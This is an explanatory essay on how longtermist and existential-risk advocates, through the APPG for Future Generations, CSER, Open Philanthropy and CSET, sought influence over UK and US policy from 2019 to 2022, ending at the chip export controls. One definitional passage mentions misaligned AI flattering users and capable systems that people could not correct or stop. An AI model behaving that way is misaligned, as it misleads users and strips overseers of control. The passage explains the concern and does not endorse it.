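# Longtermist and existential-risk ideas in US and UK policy, 2019 to 2022, and what came of them

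## What longtermism and existential risk mean, and how policy influence is traced

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Philosophers at the University of Oxford did much to develop it. They count the interests of people who may live thousands or millions of years from now, and they focus much of their attention on dangers that could prevent those people from existing. Between 2019 and 2022, people who held this view, along with researchers who study human extinction and global disasters for other reasons, gained the attention of policymakers in Westminster and Washington. They worked through university centres, a group of British parliamentarians, think tanks, paid fellowships, campaign donations and posts in government. Ministers and officials met them and adopted some of their terms, and several later policies resembled what they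 had asked for. It is harder to establish how much of this would have happened without them, because Covid-19 and rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI) were pushing governments in the same direction.

### Longtermism and the risks it concerns

Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, describe longtermism as the view that what we should do now may depend on effects thousands or even millions of years away. In this general form, the view makes the far future one important priority, possibly among several. Its time scale is much longer than that of politicians who call for long-term thinking about climate change or poverty, who usually mean decades, or at most a century.

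Strong longtermism goes further by claiming that nothing about our present actions matters more than their effect on the far future, which begins about a century from now. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), who define it this way in *The case for strong longtermism*, limit their exact thesis to the most important decisions, such as how a society spends its money or how a person chooses a career. They argue that in those decisions, any option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They defend one version of the thesis about the value of actions and another about duty.

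Much of the argument relies on calculating expected good, which is the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability. Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets as their benchmark for near-term good. The nets save a life for about $4,000, so a billion dollars would save 250,000 people. The smallest future in their table has 100 trillion people still to be born, assuming humanity stays on Earth for a million years. With that many future people, spending a billion dollars to cut the probability of extinction by more than 1 in 400 million would do more expected good than spending it on bednets. Critics distrust calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous stakes, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that their treatment of very small probabilities may be essential to the case.

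Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, argue that this standard argument supports less than many longtermists believe. It supports what they call minimal longtermism, the view that, for the sake of the far future, it is extremely important that philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers direct significantly more resources towards existential risks from technologies such as nuclear weapons, AI and biotechnology. That might take less than 2% of world output, and the far future might be irrelevant to most other decisions. On the expansive view, effects on the far future determine the value of nearly every choice, and would still do so if more than half of world output already went to improving it. Greaves and Tarsney consider the expansive view possible but much more speculative.

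The difference matters for lobbying. A request for more pandemic preparedness fits the minimal form, while a law obliging every public body to weigh the interests of future generations is closer to the expansive end. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist political philosophy*, consider the case for longtermism more robust when applied to institutions than to individual action, which they give as a reason for turning to governments.

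An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. A collapse from which civilisation never recovered would count, even if millions of people survived. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to civilisation on a global scale, whether or not humanity could recover. British advocates often preferred the term "extreme risk" when addressing officials, meaning a high-impact threat of potentially global reach. *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021) uses the term in discussing British resilience.

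Suppose one pandemic kills 10% of a world population of 8 billion, or 800 million people, and the survivors rebuild, while a second pandemic kills everyone. Both are global catastrophes, but only the second is an existential one. The second is ten times worse if only people now alive count, and about 125,000 times worse if the 100 trillion people of the small future described above count too. If the first pandemic is 100 times as likely as the second, someone who counts only present lives should worry more about the first, by a factor of ten, but a longtermist should still worry more about the second, by a factor of more than a thousand.

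Disease surveillance and protective equipment help against both, so a minister can fund them without holding any view about the distant future. A government's concern about catastrophic risk therefore does not prove that anyone in it is a longtermist.

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Researchers call a system that fails to do this misaligned. Many such failures are minor, such as a chatbot that flatters users who wanted accurate answers. The existential worry is about much more capable systems, especially artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. If people could not correct or stop a misaligned system that capable, the damage might be permanent.

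### The centres that carried the ideas before 2019

The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where researchers studied extinction, AI and engineered diseases. The astronomer Martin Rees, whose 2003 book *Our Final Century* asked whether humanity would survive the next hundred years, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, specialised in bringing AI researchers together in public. An open letter that followed a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico drew more than 8,000 signatures, and several thousand researchers signed the principles from a second conference, held two years later at Asilomar in California. Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari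 Tuna. Open Philanthropy grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many of the people in this history also came from that movement.

### The instruments of policy in Britain and the United States

In Britain, MPs and peers (members of the unelected House of Lords) who share an interest can register an all-party parliamentary group, or APPG. Brian and Hilton (2021) explain in *APPG for Future Generations Impact Report 2020 − 2021* that these groups have no formal powers or public funding, so charities or companies pay for many of the more active ones. Natasha Brian and Sam Hilton worked for the secretariat of the APPG for Future Generations, which Cambridge students set up in 2017 to represent people not yet born. An APPG can hold events and run inquiries, but its conclusions do not bind Parliament or the government.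 It also gives outsiders regular contact with sympathetic members.

A select committee carries more weight. Parliament appoints its members, a clerk manages its business, and it can require witnesses and documents. It ends an inquiry by making recommendations, and ministers reply to them. In its 2020 impact report, the APPG for Future Generations cited a finding by Benton and Russell (2013) that governments implement about 40% of select committee recommendations. That figure is an average and does not account for whether ministers would have acted anyway.

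MPs and peers who are not ministers can introduce a private member's bill. Few of these bills become law, and Brian and Hilton, who supported one, describe them as mostly campaigning devices. Ministers use a strategy paper to set out what they intend to do over some years. The paper has no legal force, and ministers may promise no more in it than a review.

In Washington, the routes into policy include authorisation acts, executive orders and congressional fellowships. Congress uses authorisation acts to set up or renew programmes, and can use them to order officials to produce assessments and plans. The money normally comes through separate appropriations acts, so a programme can exist in law and still lack funds. Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, which makes it attractive to members who want to attach a smaller measure. An executive order is a written instruction from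 the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can revoke it. A congressional fellowship places someone in the office of a member or a committee, often for a year and often at an outside organisation's expense. The fellow has no vote, but may brief the member, draft questions for hearings and work on the text of bills.

### When experts persuade governments

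Political scientists call a network of experts with a common policy aim an epistemic community. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, takes the definition from the political scientist Peter Haas: the members have recognised expertise in a field, share beliefs about causes and about what is right, agree on what counts as valid knowledge, and pursue a common policy project. One example is the group of nuclear weapons scientists and strategists who helped to bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. From a 2013 article by Mai'a Cross, Belfield takes five conditions under which such a community is more likely to persuade:

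1. The issue is uncertain and politically salient.
2. The community has access to decision-makers and other actors, and understands them.
3. The field has "policy field coherence": respected quantitative data exist, the issue involves technical systems, and the community's goals fit the norms of existing institutions.
4. The community tries to influence an early phase of policymaking, or one that technical specialists handle.
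5. Policymakers find the community credible, and it is more cohesive and more certain of its aims than its competitors.

Belfield applied the conditions to AI researchers, engineers and campaigners, and concluded that all five broadly held. The community had put autonomous weapons on the international agenda, though it had not won a ban. He expected it to have fewer opportunities for influence as the subject became less novel and more partisan.

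His paper is about AI workers, so its conclusion cannot be assumed to apply to longtermists. The third condition looks the hardest for them to meet, because nobody has frequency data on human extinction and the estimates rest heavily on judgement. Belfield also traced part of the AI community's success to its bargaining power over employers, who could not easily replace skilled staff, whereas longtermists who brief a ministry have no such power over it.

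Belfield took part in the work described here and wrote the paper while on CSER's staff. In CSER's *Meet researcher Haydn Belfield*, he recalls working earlier for the Centre for Effective Altruism and for several Labour MPs. The APPG for Future Generations listed his help among its gifts in kind, he co-wrote *Future Proof* with ten others, and the University of Cambridge's *Haydn Belfield* page records that he advised the British and American governments. He therefore knew these networks from inside and had some interest in finding them effective. The five conditions come from Cross, who had no such stake, but Belfield's judgement that the AI community met them deserves more caution.

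### A ladder of evidence

Suppose a think tank wants a health ministry to stockpile masks against a severe pandemic. Its director meets the minister, which shows only that the think tank has access. Some months later, a phrase from the think tank's report appears in a strategy paper. Officials may have read the report, or both sides may have picked up the phrase elsewhere. The ministry then creates a post or a budget for stockpiling. This is a stronger sign of influence because it commits scarce resources to the idea, although the new official may achieve little. A changed decision is stronger still, such as buying 50 million masks after planning to buy none. The strongest claim is that the ministry would not have made the decision without the think tank. Supporting that claim requires knowing what officials intended beforehand, who else was pressing them and what alternatives they had.

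A meeting and a matching phrase can mislead as evidence of influence, even when both are present. In September 2021 the United Nations published *Our Common Agenda*, a report that made commitments to future generations and discussed existential risk. Staff of the APPG for Future Generations had spoken to the UN about it in June. Brian and Hilton still rated the group's role as negligible, because they believed the UN would have done the same without the group.

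Hilton, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as weeatquince (2025), complained in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* that organisations often count meetings and newspaper mentions as impact. He set out two measures for the upper rungs. The attribution share is the percentage of outside actors' meaningful work to drive a change that one organisation did, so the shares of all the organisations add up to 100%. The counterfactual share is the probability that the change would not have happened without that organisation, and these shares can add up to more or less than 100%. If ten organisations each take one necessary step, each can claim a counterfactual share of 100%.

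In the mask case, let three organisations do 100 days of equally useful work between them. The figures are invented.

| Organisation | Work | Attribution share | Counterfactual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| University centre | 50 days on the technical case | 50% | 90% |
| Think tank | 30 days persuading officials | 30% | 60% |
| Parliamentary group | 20 days arranging a debate | 20% | 5% |
| Total | 100 days | 100% | 155% |

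The purchase would probably have failed without the university centre, because nobody else could have made the technical case in time. The parliamentary group did a fifth of the work, but the minister had almost reached a decision before the debate. A donor who looked only at attribution would overrate that debate.

In other circumstances, the attribution column would stay the same but the counterfactual column would change entirely. If officials had already decided to buy the masks, every counterfactual share would be zero. If the university centre and the think tank could each have secured the purchase alone, each would also have a counterfactual share of zero, even though the ministry would have bought nothing without at least one of them. The attribution share leaves out the work of ministers and civil servants, so an organisation responsible for half of the outside effort may have contributed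 only a small part of the total.

Both numbers are estimates, usually made by the organisation that wants the credit. Hilton scored his own group's work and lowered some of the scores when he returned to it years later.

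## The parliamentary group and the university centres in Britain, 2017 to early 2020

The APPG for Future Generations began as a recommendation in a student paper. In *Representation of future generations in United Kingdom policy-making*, Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2018) asked how Parliament could take account of people who have no vote because they do not yet exist. All three belonged to the Future of Sentience Society, a Cambridge student group that CSER helped set up in 2016. They first presented their work at CSER's conference on catastrophic risk that year.

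They compared institutions in Finland, Hungary, Israel, Singapore, Scotland and Wales. In the full text, which Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2024) republished as a book chapter, the most powerful institutions lasted the shortest time. Hungary's commissioner took up more than 200 substantive cases a year and could call for an end to activities that damaged the environment. Within about four years of creating the post, Hungary merged it with three others and cut its powers and budget. Israel's commissioner had an effective veto over legislation. The Knesset appointed no successor when the first term ended, and its members cited the cost and the commissioner's authority to interfere in their work. Finland's Committee for the Future, a standing committee of 17 parliamentarians with little formal power, had lasted since 1993.

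Jones and colleagues concluded from this that a British institution should start without substantive powers, though they admitted that a weak one might achieve too little. An APPG was a practical first step because it needed only ten interested parliamentarians. They hoped that a joint committee of both Houses would later check every government bill for its effects on future generations. They also wanted any new institution to have an explicit duty to consider existential risks from technology, which they thought most existing institutions had ignored.

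Jones and another student, Tildy Stokes, spent the summer of 2017 asking people who worked in policy for introductions to MPs. They registered the group in October, with the Labour MP Daniel Zeichner as chair and Martin Rees among the officers, and launched it in Parliament on 22 January 2018. CSER, which hosted the secretariat, reported that the group had 18 members from the two Houses by then (CSER, 2018). Rees spoke at the launch about dangers from biology, cyber-attacks and AI. Angus Hanton attended as co-founder of the Intergenerational Foundation, which campaigns for fairness between generations. He observed in *New APPG launched to fight for Future Generations* (2018) that the organisers came from the study of existential risk.

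CSER announced in 2017 that the group would help it work towards better discussions about "future generations, and hence existential risk". The broader theme of future generations could attract politicians who cared about housing, public debt or climate change but had never thought about engineered diseases, so a politician's support for it was weak evidence of interest in preventing extinction.

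### Paid staff and a distracted Parliament

Stokes and Jones had exams and limited time. Sam Hilton, then a civil servant, encouraged them to seek a grant to pay someone to run the group, and later took the job. He describes this in a chapter of Cargill and John (2021), *The Long View*, an essay collection from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. The first £28,000 came through the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an American charity. From March 2019 this money paid for Hilton to work four days a week and his colleague Caroline Baylon one.

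The first funded period cost about £38,000 in total, of which £29,250 went to Hilton and £7,300 to Baylon. Hilton's chapter dates this period from 5 March 2019 to 5 April 2020, but the group's impact report covers the 15 months to the end of May 2020. The longer period is probably right, since the salaries in the report also cover 15 months. That would make the cost about £2,500 a month. The group estimated that the total would be around £80,000 if it counted the higher pay that Hilton and Baylon could have earned elsewhere. Its funders also included the Long-Term Future Fund, which draws on donations from effective altruists, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had provided more than $250,000 by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*.

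These sums show who wanted the group to exist and how little it cost to staff. Hilton thought that without paid staff it would have shrunk and probably not survived the 2019 election. That is believable, but it does not show whether the group changed any policy.

For most of 2019 there was little opportunity to do so. The government had no majority, MPs were switching parties over Brexit, and ministers were defeated in Parliament more often than in any previous year. The group's events attracted few parliamentarians. Hilton and Baylon spent much of their time on research and drafting, and interviewed nine experts for an inquiry into long-term policymaking. In October 2021 Brian and Hilton still listed the inquiry's report as unfinished.

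In November 2019 Labour and the Greens each included a future generations bill in their election manifestos, but neither party won. The group described the pledges as independent of its work but added that it expected to have contributed. It could detect no effect from its own attempt to influence the manifestos, a letter from researchers at CSER and the Future of Humanity Institute.

Interest rose quickly after the election broke the deadlock. More than 50 parliamentarians came to the annual meeting in February 2020. The group's membership grew from 23 in March 2019 to 75 in April 2020, and 19 of the 52 additional members were MPs who joined in the two months after the election. Staff had by then been at work for nine months, so a calmer Parliament with many new MPs probably explains part of the increase. The membership gave the group a cross-party list of people it could invite and brief,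 but joining did not commit them to any policy. Donors later treated the list as a result in itself. Founders Pledge's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations* recommends the group partly because its membership had passed 100.

Hilton also counted how often speakers in parliamentary debates used the phrase "future generations". Usage had risen about 2.5-fold since the group's creation, including a 40% rise during the funded period. If both figures use the same series, usage had already grown by nearly 80% before the group had any paid staff. The staff adjusted for the volume of debate by comparing the phrase with the word "and", but they could not separate out debates on their own bill or a more general change in fashion. As Jones and colleagues had noted, British politicians were using the idea to argue about the national debt, so an MP defending spending cuts would raise the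 count as much as one warning about engineered diseases.

The group said in its mid-2020 impact report that it had not yet led to any concrete change in British policy or law. The one significant success it claimed was the House of Lords' agreement, after Covid-19 arrived, to set up a committee on risk management.

### Lord Bird's Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill

The campaign for a future generations law took about a quarter of staff time, more than any other project. Lord Bird, who founded *The Big Issue*, a magazine that gives homeless people work, became the group's co-chair in February 2019. His main aim was to end poverty in Britain. He thought a less short-sighted political system would prevent people from becoming poor, so his reasons for wanting the law did not depend on longtermism.

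His model was the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015. It gives 44 public bodies duties on wellbeing and sustainable development, and a commissioner oversees how they carry them out. The students had examined the Welsh system and found no sign that it considered catastrophic or existential risks.

The version described in UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2020) would have required public bodies across the United Kingdom to meet wellbeing objectives, publish future generations impact assessments and account for their spending on prevention. It would also have created a UK commissioner and a joint parliamentary committee, and required companies to consider their effect on national wellbeing. According to a House of Lords Library summary, which a reader posted in reply to Brian and Hilton, an assessment would have accompanied any proposed change in public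 spending, taxation or policy. A chancellor who wanted to raise fuel duty, for instance, would have had to publish an assessment of how the rise would affect future generations.

Baroness Jones first introduced the Bill on Bird's behalf on 21 October 2019 (Thomas, 2020, *Back to the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill*). The general election ended that attempt. Bird brought the Bill back in January 2020, and the Lords debated it on 13 March, after the coronavirus crisis had begun.

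Lord True, who had earlier chaired a Lords committee on fairness between generations, replied for the Cabinet Office. He agreed that a sense of duty to future generations should guide policy, but he refused to support the Bill "as it stands", according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] Debate* (2020). He considered it too broad and objected to new duties and a new public body. He was also concerned about the weight it placed on a single commissioner, the scope for legal action and the effect on companies. He cited the government's target of net zero carbon emissions by 2050 and a planned review of the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to appraising spending, as evidence that the government already looked ahead. The Big Issue reported that Baroness Brady, a Conservative, worried about the "compliance burden" on business and wanted a market-led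 solution.

The students had anticipated this kind of resistance in their paper. In Geraghty (2020), *Future Generations Bill is “the start of a movement”*, CSER presents the Bill as drawing on that paper, and the joint committee matches one of its recommendations. But the students had advised against giving a new representative of future generations substantive powers at the outset. Bird's proposals for a commissioner and for legal duties on every public body, which followed the Welsh Act, went further than this.

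Caroline Lucas, a Green MP, introduced the Bill in the Commons on 24 March 2020. Bird then put the campaign on hold to keep *The Big Issue* running and help homeless people through the pandemic. The Lords version made no further progress before the session ended.

Brian and Hilton took True's words "as it stands" to mean that ministers might accept an amended version. The secretariat helped plan a redraft that would appeal to a Parliament with a large Conservative majority. According to Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2021), a commission replaced the single commissioner, the Office for Budget Responsibility, which independently forecasts the public finances, would have to consider wellbeing and future generations, and one minister in each department would have to promote future generations' interests. This version relied more on existing offices, but it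 met only some of True's objections because the commission would still have been a new public body.

Campaigners held a "Wellbeing Week" in January 2021, when 66 MPs from eight parties had short meetings with young supporters of the Bill. More than 70 MPs, about a ninth of the Commons, and over 40 peers expressed support at some point. The government's position did not visibly change. When members of the group later wrote to the Attorney General about the rights of future generations, his office raised concerns about the Bill and suggested that existing mechanisms were sufficient.

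Bird's new version came first in the 2021 ballot for private members' bills in the Lords, which gave it priority for debating time. Only three peers spoke against it at second reading on 25 June. That month Simon Fell, a Conservative MP, took up a separate bill in the Commons (UK Parliament, 2021). The secretariat had introduced him to Bird's campaign manager. The Lords gave Bird's bill its third reading on 4 February 2022, and four days later it reached the Commons, where Fell sponsored it (UK Parliament, 2022). The session ended before the Commons passed either bill. Bird introduced another version in July 2022, but it too fell out of consideration after its session (Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] 2022-23*), and none of the versions became law.

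The Bill's passage through the Lords gave supporters a platform but created no duty, post or budget. In October 2021, while the Lords were still considering it, Brian and Hilton suggested that the group focus less on the Bill and pursue smaller changes in the same direction.

### Cambridge's account of CSER's influence

British universities submit case studies about the effects of their research to a national assessment. The results help determine their public funding, so they have a reason to claim as much as the evidence allows. The University of Cambridge's case study *Existential Risk*, prepared for the 2021 assessment, credits CSER with changes in Westminster, Brussels, Helsinki and the technology industry. Six of the twelve items of supporting evidence are testimonials, and some of the claims go far beyond the evidence listed beside them.

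| Cambridge's claim | Evidence listed | What the evidence can establish |
|---|---|---|
| CSER had a "significant influence" on the European Commission's AI white paper | A copy of CSER's advice | CSER sent the advice |
| CSER inspired the Finnish government to commission a report on existential risk | A testimonial from a professor at Tampere University | An informed observer gave CSER credit |
| CSER took part in policy meetings on deterrence and biological threats | Web pages about the two events | The meetings took place |
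| CSER's work with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, increased influence on biosecurity policy | A testimonial from the Initiative's vice-chair | A partner valued the collaboration |

The university claims that CSER researchers "created" the APPG for Future Generations with MPs and peers. In 2017 CSER said only that it had supported the group's formation, and in 2018 it named Cambridge students as the creators. Hilton's chapter likewise credits Stokes and Jones as founders, though the group's website names CSER.

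Part of the disagreement comes from Jones's position. When she co-wrote the paper, she was a doctoral student and a CSER research affiliate, and CSER researchers supervised the work. The university could therefore credit CSER with what Hilton presents as a student initiative. But Jones did not become a CSER research associate until October 2019, two years after the group was registered, and the paper is not among the six publications that the university lists as the research behind its claims. Most likely, students did the founding work, while CSER provided the conference and supervision and housed the secretariat.

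The university also quotes the group's coordinator as saying that without CSER's research the group "would not exist". Hilton, who held that title, was a CSER research affiliate, so this is a colleague's judgement. It is still plausible, because the paper proposed the group and one of its authors later set it up.

The university's strongest claim about Bird's Bill is harder to accept. It depends on the recollection of Bird, a grateful ally, who the university says confirmed that without CSER his campaign would not have started and the draft would not exist. Yet he told the Lords in February 2022 that the Bill had started "very much as an imitation" of the Welsh Act Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] Debate* (2022). The group's first impact report shows that he already had plans for a bill in March 2019, when Hilton and Baylon started work, and that he visited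 CSER on 1 March to discuss it. CSER may have encouraged him to act and advised on the text, but he could have copied the Welsh Act without its help.

### *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*

CSER and the Future of Humanity Institute had more direct contact with security officials through their 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which grew out of a workshop they organised together. The report surveyed how people might use AI to carry out cyber-attacks and physical attacks and to manipulate information, and proposed ways to reduce the danger. Most of these threats involved people misusing AI that worked as intended, so officials could take them seriously without accepting any argument about misaligned AGI.

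The university cites a single footnote in each of two official publications as evidence of the report's reach. One is the House of Lords AI committee's report from the 2017–19 session, and the other is a paper on using standards to reduce AI risks, from a public-private programme that the US Department of Homeland Security and defence intelligence officials led. The footnotes show that the drafters knew of the report, which is useful evidence of access to official discussion, but they do not identify any recommendation that either government adopted.

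A later series of workshops is somewhat better evidence. CSER, the Alan Turing Institute and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a British government body, organised the workshops to study propaganda and information campaigns. The university says the 2018 report prompted them. If so, the report led a government laboratory to commit staff time to the subject, but this does not show whether defence policy changed.

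Cambridge's boldest claim is that OpenAI followed CSER's recommendation that researchers consider risks before publishing when it delayed publication of some results in early 2019. The university supports this with a testimonial from the Partnership on AI, a coalition that later worked with CSER on publication norms. But OpenAI was one of the organisations behind the 2018 report, and its staff may have brought their own concerns about publication to it. OpenAI's later conduct therefore does not establish whether the recommendation or those concerns came first.

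### Downing Street and a British ARPA

Boris Johnson's arrival as prime minister in July 2019 seemed to offer a more direct way to influence government. His chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, wanted a British version of ARPA, the American defence agency that funds high-risk research. Bostrom, Belfield and Hilton recommended how to design one in written evidence that CSER lists as *UK ARPA – Key Recommendations*.

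Downing Street's enthusiasm for new technology did not guarantee researchers a meeting there. Researchers wrote to party leaders before the 2019 election partly to decide whether and how to approach Number 10. The APPG for Future Generations reported that a last-minute veto had disrupted the plan, but did not say who was responsible. The episode shows that the researchers wanted to reach the prime minister's office and disagreed about whether to try, but it is not evidence that Cummings listened to them.

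Britain created such an agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, under a 2022 act. The Conservatives had promised one in their 2019 manifesto, so its creation is weak evidence of influence by Bostrom, Belfield and Hilton.

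## A Georgetown think tank and the national-security route in Washington, 2019 to 2022

In January 2019, two months before the APPG for Future Generations had any paid staff, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to Georgetown University. The money launched the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that advises policymakers on how new technologies affect national and international security. The grant came to $11 million a year, while the parliamentary group spent about £30,000. At the launch, Georgetown described CSET as the largest American centre for AI and policy and promised nonpartisan analysis and attention to ethics. It did not mention human extinction or the far future.

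### What Open Philanthropy wanted from the grant

*Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* is Open Philanthropy's fullest account of why it funded the center. Open Philanthropy expected governments to face more demands for action on AI as research advanced, and thought their decisions could greatly change AI's benefits and dangers. Nobody could foresee the details in 2019, so it paid for better advice over the long run instead of backing a particular law.

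Open Philanthropy also worried about the habits of the officials whom CSET would advise. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, had argued in his report *Technology Roulette* that national-security officials concentrate too much on having better technology than their rivals. A country with the best weapons can still have an accident with them. It can also suffer what Danzig called emergent effects, such as the First World War, which arise from a whole system and can't be identified by examining one part. Open Philanthropy agreed with him and had paid for outreach about his report. It counted arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes among the possible emergent effects of AI, and feared that the single-minded pursuit of superiority could make such risks much worse. Yet the policy later most closely associated with CSET's former staff was meant to keep the United States ahead.

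Open Philanthropy also had doubts about the grant. It thought advanced AI was so speculative and poorly understood that useful advice might not yet be possible, and that CSET might provoke harmful early regulation by drawing attention to AI as a security matter. It still called the grant an excellent bet under its "hits-based" approach, which accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes. CSET's staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's account of the grant before publication, so it may omit the funder's bluntest reservations.

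Much of Open Philanthropy's case for funding the think tank depended on Jason Matheny, the founding director. He had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, and had served as an assistant director of national intelligence. He had also co-chaired the task force that wrote the White House's 2016 plan for AI research. Before his intelligence career he had worked in global health, and he had been a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute. Open Philanthropy took references from defence and intelligence leaders, who respected him, and believed that he shared its interest in doing as much good as possible at the lowest cost. Few people could have satisfied both those leaders and the funder, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left.

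Of the seven other founding staff described on the grant page, only Helen Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy. Most of the team came from the institutions that CSET hoped to advise. William Hannas had been the CIA's lead open-source analyst of Chinese science and technology, Michael Sulmeyer had planned cyber policy at the Pentagon, and Jamie Baker had been chief judge of the military's highest appeal court. One of CSET's stated goals was to prepare staff and students for important posts in the policy community, so their later moves into government were intended.

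### More than $100 million by 2021

Open Philanthropy gave another $8 million in January 2021, mainly for work on security and AI. Sources differ on the size of a larger increase in August. CSET announced that Open Philanthropy had agreed to raise its grant by $42 million, bringing total funding for 2019 to 2025 above $100 million. Open Philanthropy's database lists an August grant of $38.92 million over three years. The EA Forum wiki entry *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* at one point gave "more than $50 million", perhaps by adding the January grant to CSET's figure. The three grants in the funder's records add up to $101.9 million, which is consistent with CSET's total, so the discrepancy makes little difference to the scale of the support.

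CSET's other donors gave far less. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation had committed $5 million over five years to a project on AI and cybersecurity. CSET's staff were free to choose their subjects because they did not have to win a contract for every paper, but they depended on one donor for nearly all of their budget.

By August 2021 Matheny had left for the White House, and Dewey Murdick, a former IARPA colleague, was director. Open Philanthropy went ahead with the increase despite its warning about Matheny's departure. Murdick told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that the first grant had been "basically a risk" and that the new one was a validation (*CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*). CSET then had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports. The new grant is some evidence that Open Philanthropy was satisfied, but neither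 the grant nor these figures show whether CSET had changed any policy.

### How a worry about AI became a question about chips

For its first two years CSET planned to concentrate on AI and security, particularly national competitiveness and the movement of talent and knowledge between countries. These subjects suited Washington because the government already had offices that dealt with visas and exports. Research on them could also produce the respected data that Belfield listed among his conditions for expert influence. Analysts could count, for example, how many AI researchers a country trains or how many of its factories can make an advanced chip.

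Chips were an especially attractive way to influence the development of AI because training an advanced model takes a great deal of computing power. A rival can copy software and data cheaply, but it has to buy or make its chips. To make the best ones, it needs machines sold by a few companies, including ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States. If the governments of those three countries block sales of the machines, they can limit how much AI another country can train on chips it makes itself. Policymakers call such a narrow point in a supply chain a chokepoint.

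Three CSET papers from 2020 developed this idea, according to WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*, an investigation from August 2025:

- In February, Tarun Chhabra and his co-authors recommended that the United States and its main allies coordinate the terms on which they exported leading AI chips to China.
- In April, Saif Khan and a co-author argued for controls on chipmaking equipment, so that China would remain "reliant on democracies for state-of-the-art chips".
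- In August, Ben Buchanan identified computing power as a key input to AI and warned that the United States was probably running out of time to restrain China's access to it.

As WIRED summarises them, the papers are about competition between democracies and China, and existential risk plays no part in their recommendations. The authors may still have mentioned it or worried about it privately, but an official could have accepted all three proposals without having heard of longtermism. CSET also worked on faults in the technology itself. The project that Hewlett supported, for instance, included research on vulnerabilities in machine-learning systems. The danger of accidents, which had featured heavily in Open Philanthropy's reasons for the grant, was still a concern, but government officials had a more obvious use for the work on chips and China.

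### Through the AI Commission to the White House and RAND

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to study how AI could strengthen American security. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Matheny was a commissioner and kept the seat while he ran CSET. In 2021 the Commission published its final report, of about 750 pages. It recommended that the United States coordinate with allies to control exports of advanced chipmaking equipment and stay at least two generations ahead of China in microelectronics.

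CSET lists the Commission among the bodies that cited its research, and the Commission's recommendation closely matched what Khan and his co-author had proposed. This is stronger evidence of being heard than the footnotes Cambridge offered for CSER. But CSET's director sat on the Commission, so the recommendation was not an independent endorsement. CSET was also not the only possible source of the idea. Chris McGuire, who led research at the Commission, told The Wire China (*Walling Off China*, 2025) that his colleagues had noticed a chokepoint, and that President Trump's first administration had already demonstrated the legal tools for using it.

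Matheny, Chhabra, Khan, Buchanan and McGuire soon had the chance to carry out their proposals. All five had joined President Biden's administration by 2021, and they worked mainly at the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Matheny held a senior post on technology and national security. Staff had instructions to start work on controls for chipmaking equipment as early as the transition between Biden's election and his inauguration. Other CSET staff were serving as fellows in Congress and the executive branch.

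Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, told The Wire China that CSET and the Commission were the two most influential outside institutions in developing possible policies. He had no obvious reason to flatter either, but he was comparing them only with other outside institutions, not with the president, his advisers or the Commerce Department.

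Matheny moved in 2019 from IARPA to CSET, where money from Open Philanthropy paid for his job. CSET was founded partly to prepare people for jobs like the one he took at the White House in 2021. He left the administration in 2022 to become president and chief executive of RAND, a research organisation that often works for the government and that later had a part in Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

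### The export controls of 7 October 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of sensitive goods. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) was an interim final rule, so it could take effect before officials had considered public comments. The restrictions on chipmaking equipment applied at once, those on support from Americans five days later, and those on advanced chips and supercomputers on 21 October.

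A company now needed a licence to send China the most powerful computing chips, or computers that contained them. It also needed one for goods that would help China to build supercomputers or develop its own chipmaking equipment. The rule covered certain goods made outside the United States, if American technology had gone into them, and it restricted Americans from helping some Chinese factories to develop or produce chips without a licence. In Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), officials gave the thresholds at which a Chinese factory fell under the new licence requirement:

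- For logic chips, which carry out calculations, the threshold was the 16 or 14 nanometre generation or anything more advanced, with non-planar transistors.
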